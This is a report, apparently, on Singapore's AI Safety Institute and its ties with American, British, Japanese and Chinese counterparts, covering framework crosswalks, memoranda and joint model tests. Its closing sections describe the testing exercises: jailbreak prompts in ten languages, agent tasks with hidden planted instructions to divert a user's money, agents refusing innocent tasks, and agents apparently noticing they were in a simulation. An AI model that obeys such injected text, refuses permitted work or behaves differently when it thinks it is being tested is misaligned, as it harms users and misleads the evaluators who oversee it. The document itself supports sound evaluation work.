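# Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its ties with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and China

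## Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its four counterparts

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), which dates from May 2024, is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Governments began setting up such bodies in late 2023, most under the name "AI safety institute" (AISI). Singapore AISI works with its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Singapore also meets Chinese researchers and officials at conferences and in government dialogues.

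Such an institute mainly evaluates models by setting them tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, then scoring the results. UK AISI, the British institute, says the aim is to measure capabilities that may pose risks. The American institute concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes a programme closer to everyday use, which tests whether safety measures work in languages other than English and whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) leak data during routine work. The institute also studies emotional dependency and "cognitive offloading", people's habit of leaving their thinking to a machine. A small country can offer bigger partners useful research on subjects like these, and the work probably requires less secret information than testing for bioweapons knowledge.

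### Who does what in Singapore

On 22 May 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which writes Singapore's AI governance frameworks, designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as the country's AI Safety Institute, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre belongs to Nanyang Technological University. In June 2022, IMDA had appointed the university to set it up, as EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reported at the time. The centre first worked on "trust technologies" such as privacy protection, safe data sharing and digital identity, and took on AI safety later.

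The money also predates the institute. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funder of science, put S$50 million into the centre over five years, starting on 1 October 2022. That is about US$8 million a year, compared with US$10 million a year for the American institute. But the Singapore grant also pays for research grants to universities, joint projects with companies, test environments for data sharing, and the training of 100 research staff, so AI safety gets only part of it. On the original schedule, the grant runs out in autumn 2027.

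Two organisations therefore share the institute's name. The centre leads the research. According to Singapore AISI, IMDA is the "overall government agency" for the institute. It develops baseline policy and leads dealings with other institutes and governments. IMDA also contributes to the technical work, so a test report that credits "Singapore AISI" may refer to people at either organisation. IMDA's parent ministry is the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until 2024. The ministry answers for AI policy in parliament and sometimes signs agreements itself.

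Singapore was making agreements on AI before it had a safety institute, and IMDA has continued to make them since. In October 2023 IMDA and the US standards agency finished matching their AI governance frameworks to each other. A month later MCI (2023) told parliament that Singapore would build on this through a bilateral AI Governance Group with the United States, and that it had a research partnership with the UK's institute. Singapore did not have its own institute for another six months. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) names IMDA as Microsoft's partner in an agreement on AI safety. The two sides signed the memorandum on 12 June 2026, according to Lee's *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026).

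In October 2026 the ministry, MDDI, signed a memorandum with the American AI company Anthropic on technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Announcing it, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann spoke of "working with AI safety institutes in Singapore". The slip is easy to make, but it is usually IMDA or the ministry, rather than the institute, that enters into such agreements. Similarly, the British government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which, according to UK AISI, include commitments to work with the British institute.

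### The American, British, Japanese and Chinese bodies

The American institute has had three names in three years. The US government announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit in Britain, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* notes that it had no regulatory authority. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "super intelligence". CAISI has since become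 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

It still relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to make agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks. CAISSI is also to assess "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure US dominance of international standards. The office is weak at present. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI still issues guidance, and in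 early December NIST was inviting comments on its draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

The British institute grew out of the same 2023 summit, held at Bletchley Park. It is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its budget is about eight times the American institute's, according to figures from ABC News. It relies on developers' consent for access to their models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared models with it for evaluation before release, under agreements with the institute. CEPA also reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which gives it access and experience that few other governments can offer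 a partner.

The Japanese government launched Japan AISI, which has kept its name, on 14 February 2024 to examine methods of evaluating AI safety, with Akiko Murakami as director (METI, *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024). It is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the police and the defence ministry, along with five related organisations (Japan AISI, 2026). It therefore coordinates across government more than the British or American office does. Japan AISI compared the different national models and observed that their variety makes coordination between countries harder. Singapore's model, a university centre backed by an agency, adds to that variety.

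China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions whose backers presented it in that role in 2025. It is the hardest of the four to compare with Singapore AISI because it is not a single government office. The American institute, CAISI, has evaluated two Chinese models on its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In July, CAISI and UK AISI together tested a third, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

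### The Network

Singapore is also tied to the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has had its current name since a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the new name as a sign of changed priorities. The new name omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs. Britain became the Network's coordinator when the name changed.

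The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The membership was the same in December 2025 and in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The group mostly produces evaluation methods. Around the Seoul meeting, it completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. Singapore AISI contributed a paper on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. A bank's chatbot, for example, consists of a model plus data, tools and filters, and can fail in ways that the model alone would not.

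Membership in the Network commits a country to little. The United States is still a member, and NIST announced an earlier set of agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the Network's joint test of AI agents, lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

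### Six forms a tie can take

Announcements in this field tend to use one word, "cooperation", for arrangements that have little in common. One way to rank them is by how much each side has to commit or hand over. From weakest to strongest:

1. **Individuals attend a conference.** Researchers, and sometimes officials, speak or put their names to a text. They commit nobody but themselves, even where a government is the host.
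2. **A policy dialogue.** Officials of two governments meet to talk about policy. Singapore has one of these with each great power: a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China, as MDDI (2026) told parliament.
3. **A crosswalk.** Two agencies draw up a table that shows which items in one governance framework correspond to which items in the other. A company that has followed one can then see how far it has met the other. The 2023 exercise between IMDA and NIST was of this kind. It takes real work on the documents, but nobody tests a model.
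4. **A memorandum.** The two sides sign a statement of what they intend to do together. Such a text rarely binds anyone in law, and its worth depends on what follows.
5. **A joint test.** Institutes run tests on the same models with a shared method, which obliges them to show each other how they work and where their methods fail. The British and American test of Kimi K3 is an example, as is a study of data leakage by agents that Singapore carried out with South Korea.
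6. **Shared access to unreleased models.** A government lets a partner test a system that the public cannot yet use, or two governments test one together. The US and UK institutes did so before the release of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. This takes the most trust, since the developer has to agree as well and a leak would be costly.

The order is imperfect because a finished crosswalk may be more useful than a memorandum that nobody acts on, and institutes can test together without having signed anything. It also leaves out the number of parties. In the Network's test of agents, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led the part on cyberattacks, but the test was the work of a group of nine, not a British-Singaporean agreement.

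Singapore's position looks weakest at the top step. Koh reported that on the day Anthropic announced its memorandum with MDDI, Michael Sellitto, the company's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's major backers and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, but this evidently does not give the state's testers early access.

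### Washington, Beijing and the same institute

The governments differ most over whether Singapore can keep technical ties with both Washington and Beijing. The United States and China each now have an initiative for other countries to join: Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China has proposed. When a member of parliament asked in September 2026 where Singapore stood between the two, MDDI confirmed that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and said it would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements. MDDI also called one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives "less meaningful" than the overall relationship with each partner.

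Singapore and the United States differ on what testing is for. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, argued at the FutureChina Global Forum later that month that countries with different approaches to regulation can still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). On that view, a good test is useful to everyone, like a good crash test for cars, and Singapore loses nothing by developing it with two rivals. CAISSI's mandate conflicts with this view. If evaluation is partly a means of probing an adversary's systems and winning the contest over standards, then Washington has reason to be wary of a partner that shares its methods with Beijing, especially if the technical tie is close.

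## The United States: matched frameworks and pressure to choose a side

The clearest results of Singapore's AI safety ties with the United States are two tables that match AI Verify, Singapore's testing checklist for companies, to NIST's guidance for American companies. The first dates from October 2023, before either country had a safety institute, and the second from May 2025. Since then, the State Department has begun pressing for commitment to a US-led coalition that excludes China.

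### How a crosswalk works

The American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST arranged it by what an organisation should do: govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" covers policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it affects, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means acting on the results. The four parts contain a total of 19 numbered categories.

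AI Verify is a checklist, in use since 2022 according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. It is organized around 11 principles, such as transparency, safety and fairness. For each principle, it lists the outcomes a company should aim for, the steps that lead there and the evidence that would show the company took them. The company ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and adds an explanation if necessary. Most of the evidence is paperwork, such as a policy document or a log, but in a few places the company has to run software. For a generative AI system, the company has to try to provoke harmful output and file the scores from a testing tool.

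NIST sorted its items by activity and IMDA sorted its own by desired quality, so the two lists don't match one to one. In NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify* (2023), the two agencies listed the related AI Verify checks beside each of the 19 American categories. The first category, on having risk policies in place, has checks from nine headings beside it.

### One row of the 2023 table

The category MANAGE 3 has one of the shorter rows. It reads "AI risks and benefits from third-party entities are managed", and it matters to any company that buys its AI from someone else. The table gives only the numbers of the matching checks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* (2024), by a think tank on privacy law, prints the wording beside them. In short form, this is what a company has to do:

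| AI Verify check (2023 numbering) | The company's task |
|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1 | Tell users how it uses their personal data |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | Assess the vendor's claim about a model's accuracy |
| Data Governance 8.1 | Keep up the quality of its data over time |
| Data Governance 8.2 | Know where the data came from and how it has changed since |
| Data Governance 8.3 | Follow regulations or industry standards on data |
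| Accountability 9.5 | Assess whether a bought-in "black box" model suits the purpose, and where its limits lie |

Suppose a recruitment firm buys a model that ranks job applications, and the vendor claims that it agrees with experienced recruiters 95% of the time. The accuracy check applies, and the current edition of the *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives its steps, which are to put together a test set, run the model on it and review the results. The firm takes a few hundred old applications, compares the model's ranking with its own recruiters' decisions, and finds that they agree 80% of the time. Once it writes this up, it can tick "Yes" for the check.

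The firm completed the check even though the vendor's claim was wrong, because the evidence required is a record of the assessment and there is no pass mark. The accountability check would also require the firm to consider whether 80% is good enough for choosing whom to interview, but the firm makes that judgement itself.

The transparency check shows how loose a match can be. It involves telling applicants about their personal data, which has little to do with managing a supplier. The link appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's wording for another row. One step under the check is to publish a privacy policy, which can disclose that third parties are involved.

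The row shows that NIST and IMDA both judged these six checks to be relevant to third-party risk. If an American client asks the recruitment firm how it handles MANAGE 3, the firm can use six pieces of paperwork it already has instead of starting again. The row does not show that the six checks cover everything in MANAGE 3. For instance, none of them deals with what happens if the vendor goes bankrupt or has a security breach, though the current edition of AI Verify does have a check for this, on contracts, liability and fallback plans. Neither agency promised in the table to accept the other's paperwork.

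The table also works better for finding the checks that match an American category than for the reverse. The accuracy check, 3.13, appears in five of the 19 rows, sometimes as part of a range. A company that has completed it has therefore done a small part of five American categories but probably hasn't completed any of them.

Six of the references in the 2023 table are to a heading called "Organisational Considerations". The Future of Privacy Forum marks all six as still in development, so the agencies had matched some of NIST's categories to unfinished checks. The table is also out of date, because IMDA has since renumbered the checklist and moved the accuracy check from 3.13 to 3.12.

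### The generative AI table of May 2025

The second crosswalk is much more detailed. In 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile, a companion to its framework that suggests actions for systems that produce text, images or code. NIST (2025) matched these actions one at a time to individual AI Verify checks. The table has 212 rows, compared with 19 in 2023, and every action in it has at least one matching check.

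The extra detail makes it easier to see what the two agencies have in common. Eighteen of the American actions correspond to a pair of Singaporean checks on content provenance, which covers methods such as watermarks for tracing where content came from and whether AI made it. All seven actions in one group on third-party suppliers correspond to the check on contracts and fallback plans that had no counterpart in the MANAGE 3 row. Hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which dominate the American institute's own testing, appear here as examples within broader checks on harmful content and misuse. A company has to document that it looked for such problems and took measures against them, which is very different from a government laboratory testing whether a model will give weapons advice.

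All 212 American actions have a match in AI Verify, partly because IMDA appears to have used the American document when drafting parts of its update. AI Verify's safety principle had six outcomes in 2023 and now has ten. One of the additions concerns "TEVV", NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and all five American actions in the corresponding group map to it. The security principle recommends the NIST framework by name as a reference. Adopting American material is sensible for a small country if its companies sell to American customers, but it means that the close fit is only partly a result of two agencies reaching the same view independently.

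IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Singapore's copy of the table, is dated 28 May 2025, four months after President Trump returned to office and six days before the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. Work on shared frameworks therefore continued at least that long after the change of government. It probably helped that a crosswalk is a very uncontroversial form of cooperation, since the table is public and non-binding and mainly saves companies some paperwork. The plan for it was also a year old by then.

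### What the two governments planned in June 2024

That plan appears in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S.-Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a fact sheet that the two governments agreed on. It accompanied a meeting on 5 June 2024 between then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, two weeks after Singapore AISI was established.

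NIST and IMDA said they intended to match their frameworks for generative AI and to explore cooperation on testing, guidelines and benchmarks. The two safety institutes were "planning important collaborations" on the science of AI safety, which would help connect a global network of such bodies. The plans also included an AI Talent Bridge, a training programme emphasising young people and women.

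According to the fact sheet, nearly 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, and the existing and promised AI investments of US firms with Singaporean partners came to more than S$50 billion (US$37 billion). Cooperation on AI safety was one part of a much larger commercial relationship, and other parts had their own channels. The AI Governance Group that Singapore's ministry announced to parliament in 2023, for example, belongs to a separate dialogue between the two governments on critical and emerging technologies. That dialogue was also to produce a roadmap for digital economic cooperation, with AI among its priorities.

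A fact sheet is weaker than a memorandum because the two sides only describe what they intend to do, but readers can check parts of it. NIST and IMDA delivered the generative AI table in just under a year, and the global network followed in November 2024.

It is harder to hold anyone to the sentence about the two institutes, because it has no stated subject, date or product. The crosswalk does not really count towards it, because it was NIST and IMDA's work on rules for companies, while the institutes were supposed to advance the science. A joint study looks unlikely for now, since CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

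Singapore has opened another route to model testing by dealing directly with American companies. IMDA's memorandum with Microsoft and MDDI's with Anthropic, both from 2026, do not depend on CAISSI, though they still require the US government to keep letting these companies share their models abroad.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The US State Department has been building its own coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the supply of what AI runs on, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) lists Singapore among the seven countries that signed the founding declaration in December 2025, with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and another text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35.

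That month Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to those 35 countries. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes the letter's central argument: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The department wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that a signatory could not also belong to overlapping initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. The draft does not name China, but a US official confirmed to Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send the letter, or whether it would change the wording first.

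The immediate cause was Kazakhstan, the only country then known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO. Singapore has signed Pax Silica and has been invited to join WAICO, so it would face the same choice if it accepted.

Washington has a reasonable case, which is strongest on supply chains. An export control is only as effective as its least strict participant. If nine countries refuse to sell China a machine for making advanced chips and a tenth sells it, China gets the machine and the nine lose the business for nothing. Pax Silica members also get access to shared investment opportunities, and a government that takes these while helping to build the rival organisation weakens a coalition it benefits from. A country in both groups will also hear both groups' plans, which makes the other members more careful about what they say in front of it.

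The argument could also apply to AI testing, though the draft letter, as Reuters describes it, does not extend it that far. An institute that knows how to draw out a model's hacking skills also knows something about getting around the model's safeguards, which gives Washington a reason to guard such methods.

Singapore has some grounds to complain about the demand, because Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding and Singapore signed it eight months before anyone reported that it might require members to stay out of other organisations. The threat of exclusion may also not be very credible. American officials had welcomed Kazakhstan for its critical minerals when China was using its near-monopoly over such minerals as leverage in the tariff war. If the coalition expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose some of the supplies it exists to secure. Singapore has no comparable mines, but its 6,000 American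 companies may give the United States a reason to keep it in.

The letter's logic also fits some kinds of cooperation much better than others. It fits chips well because they are scarce, and a chip that goes to China is not available to anyone else. The crosswalks, however, are public documents that a company in Shanghai can download as easily as one in Chicago, so nothing leaks if Singapore also talks to Chinese officials about AI governance. Washington's worry makes more sense for unreleased models and unpublished methods for attacking them, which fall between these two cases.

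### Singapore signs again

Three months after the draft letter became public, Singapore moved closer to the coalition by signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. It signed at a retreat that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, had convened for Pax Silica's founders. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release, the other signatories were the six remaining founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not Kazakhstan.

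The new text goes further than a general statement about supply chains. The signatories agreed on a common way to identify assets that need protection, namely sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems. They called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules against "undue access, influence or control", and proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The ten governments call themselves "aligned partners", a phrase Singapore would not use lightly.

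The declaration's effect on Singapore AISI may depend largely on how the partners define a sensitive technology. Their definition includes software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a serious military or intelligence advantage. That clearly excludes a checklist for companies, but it might cover a collection of working techniques for making a model help with a cyberattack. If it does, the declaration would give the US government a basis for asking Singapore what it shares with Chinese researchers. Formally, though, Singapore can still join other organisations, because nothing in the reported text bars signatories from doing so.

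Singapore remained subject to American controls after signing. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that two days after the ceremony, Teo assured businesses at home that legitimate companies would keep "trusted access" to critical AI infrastructure. The United States was introducing new restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of advanced computing chips to Singapore. Such rules usually reflect a fear that chips sold to one country will end up in another, in this case China.

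An American official could argue that this is why the coalition needs firmer commitments, since nobody can relax controls on a trading hub before trusting its enforcement. But Singapore helped found the coalition and signed both of its declarations, and its companies still face new licensing rules for AI chips. If alignment gives Singapore so little certainty about supply, Singapore has less reason to give up ties with China than the draft letter implies.

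## The United Kingdom and Japan: a signed agreement and joint tests of AI models

Singapore has signed a memorandum on AI safety with the United Kingdom but apparently has no equivalent with Japan. This has made little difference to the published work. Singapore has tested AI models with both countries, each time in an exercise of the Network that included other institutes, and Japan helped to lead one of these exercises.

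### The 2024 memorandum with the United Kingdom

Josephine Teo and Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology secretary, signed the Memorandum of Cooperation on Collaboration on the Safety of Artificial Intelligence in London on 6 November 2024. It is an agreement between two governments about the work of their institutes. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists four areas of work:

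1. research into safer AI systems and into managing their risks
2. international standards and protocols, possibly through the Network
3. exchange of knowledge between the two institutes
4. joint development of frameworks for testing AI systems at every stage of their life.

The ministry adds that the memorandum sets out ways to deepen the cooperation, "including frameworks around information sharing and intellectual property rights". The announcement doesn't describe these frameworks. UK AISI tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers, so it could hardly pass its findings to Singapore without rules on who may see them. If the two institutes write a test together, they also have to agree on who owns it and whether either may publish it or lend it to a company.

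Singapore and the United Kingdom were already cooperating when their ministers signed the agreement. In June 2023 the two governments signed a memorandum on emerging technologies that committed them to explore working together on AI, and by November Singapore also had a research partnership with the new British institute. By late 2024 IMDA, the Digital Trust Centre, UK AISI and its parent ministry were in regular contact about research, standards and safety testing. The 2023 memorandum was one of five under a digital economy agreement that took effect in 2022. The others covered subjects such as digital identity and trade documents, so the relationship began with commerce and later expanded to AI safety.

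Two years after the signing, the two institutes do not appear to have published a test or a study as a pair. They may well exchange results privately, which is part of the memorandum's purpose. But Britain has done more publicly with other partners. In May 2026, UK AISI's parent ministry, DSIT, announced a pact with Australia on AI security risks (DSIT, 2026). In October, Britain renewed its partnership with Canada. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In its account of the Singapore agreement, MDDI mentions nothing as specific as a staff exchange.

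### Japan's broader agreements with Singapore

Singapore's nearest equivalent agreement with Japan predates both countries' AI safety institutes. On 2 July 2022, Japan's communications minister and Teo signed a memorandum on the digital economy, AI, cybersecurity and communications technology, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan and Singapore sign Memorandum of Cooperation on Digital Economy*. MDDI's *Singapore & Japan sign Memorandum of Cooperation on Digital Economy* describes the memorandum's purpose as exchanging information on policies and regulations, promoting digital trade and making the two countries' frameworks work together. AI is one of several subjects the memorandum covers, and its stated aims do not include testing models.

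In March 2026, Prime Ministers Lawrence Wong and Takaichi Sanae announced a strategic partnership between Singapore and Japan on the 60th anniversary of diplomatic relations (Singapore Prime Minister's Office, *Joint Statement on the Establishment of a Strategic Partnership*, 2026). Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site, reported that they agreed to deepen collaboration on AI safety, governance and models that respect local languages and cultures. They also set up a policy dialogue between MDDI and Japan's communications ministry.

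Officials held the first of these dialogues in May 2026. They discussed AI, digital infrastructure, online safety and quantum-safe technology, and agreed to keep working on common policy issues, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of First Singapore-Japan Digital Cooperation Dialogue* (2026). The two governments also signed a more specific agreement in another field, a 2026 memorandum on quantum technology listed in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-Singapore Relations*. For AI safety, a prime ministers' statement gives political backing but leaves the two institutes to decide what they do together.

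### The pilot test of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint testing exercise, in October and November 2024. Their technical staff met every week and tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions): school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages. They wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same results, and they knew that the first two benchmarks were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

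Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy on the mathematics questions, while the final British and American figures were 94.8% and 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how long the model could reason. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

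The institutes' reading-comprehension scores differed because they chose to prompt the model differently. The US institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain kept their instructions basic and got 77.5 and 73.3. A gap of nearly ten points is harmless in a reading-comprehension test, but in a test of hacking skill, the same difference in effort could lead one institute to report a dangerous ability that another had missed.

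### The multilingual test of February 2025

Developers train and test most models mainly in English, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay. The Network looked for such failures in its second exercise. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The Network had published a summary of them at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), which anyone can download and run. They took 699 English prompts on five kinds of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes then used machine translation to produce over 6,000 translated prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third AI model graded each response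 as acceptable or not, and people at the participating institutes graded the responses in the languages they knew. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

The ten languages tested were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* correctly includes English in the ten, while MLex's *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives at Paris summit* (2025) refers to "10 non-English languages". The Network's own summary may have caused the confusion, because it describes translating questions "into ten languages" and then names English as one of them.

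The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues do not disclose which model is which. Results in other languages were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. Mandarin and Japanese lagged, as did languages with little training data, such as Kiswahili.

Results in some languages and categories were well below the averages. On jailbreaking, the weakest category overall, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best non-English language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

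Some responses were hard to classify as safe or unsafe. When a tester asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological father, the model produced near-gibberish about a film star, then switched to English and said that Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavik. Nobody could misuse that answer, but it didn't show that the model's safeguards worked. During the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" grade for such cases.

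The AI grader was unreliable in several languages. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and on at most 5% in each of the other four languages. These disagreements matter because an institute that wants to test thousands of responses cheaply has to rely on an automated grader.

The AI and human graders disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended asking a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the response as factual and properly caveated, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

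Human grading had its own problems. Most languages had few graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, translated its prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

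Both models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to the models people use now. The method has remained more useful than the scores. Singapore published the prompts and measures in Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit, and the Network reused much of the method in its next exercise.

### The test of AI agents

The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents in two strands, a Singaporean one on fraud and data leaks and a British one on cybersecurity. For the Singaporean strand, Seah and colleagues describe 156 tasks in each of nine languages, a list that added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as a fake email system, so that their mistakes could not hurt anyone.

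In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent opened contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger, which the agent had to ignore. The remaining tasks, all about leaks, were innocent but easy to get wrong. For example, an agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

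The agents passed about 40% of the English tasks, slightly more than the average for other languages. The larger model, whose weights are private, passed about 33% of tasks in its worst language and 57% in its best. The smaller, open-weight model passed about 14% in its worst and 35% in its best. The larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one did not. No language was consistently safer across the different kinds of task.

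In the other 60% of English cases, the agents did not always fail by doing something harmful. An agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or, in the password type of task, by being unable to use the tools. Technical failures occurred in around 30% of innocent tasks in English.

This is one reason not to compare the 40% directly with the 85% or 74% from the multilingual test. A chatbot can pass by saying something harmless, whereas the agent with the tweets has to do the job and leave out the password, or stop and ask. The two exercises also used different models, harms, prompts and languages. Seah and colleagues still think the drop may reflect a real difficulty with agents. Even the best combinations of model and risk had pass rates of only about 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise. Their view seems plausible, but confirming or rejecting it would require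 testing the same model as both chatbot and agent on matching tasks.

Grading also became harder. On average, the two AI graders disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of runs, according to the British institute's summary of the exercise by Seah and colleagues. The AI graders were usually too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI graders classified the request as innocent. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the human graders.

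The lessons on method were mostly practical:

- **Make the tools realistic.** A simulated GitHub search did not understand commands that work on the real site, so agents failed for using them. In at least seven English runs an agent seemed to notice that it was in a simulation, and such an agent may behave differently in real use.
- **Translate code with care.** If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent fails for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
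- **Settle doubtful cases first.** Testers need to agree in advance whether, say, sending a patient's details to a doctor without anonymising them counts as a leak.
- **Read the whole run.** An agent can reason its way towards something harmful and then fail to do it, which a look at the final result would miss.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on public hacking exercises and varied the settings one at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Most changes made little difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes. The testers also found faults in the test environment in 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

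### How far these ties are bilateral

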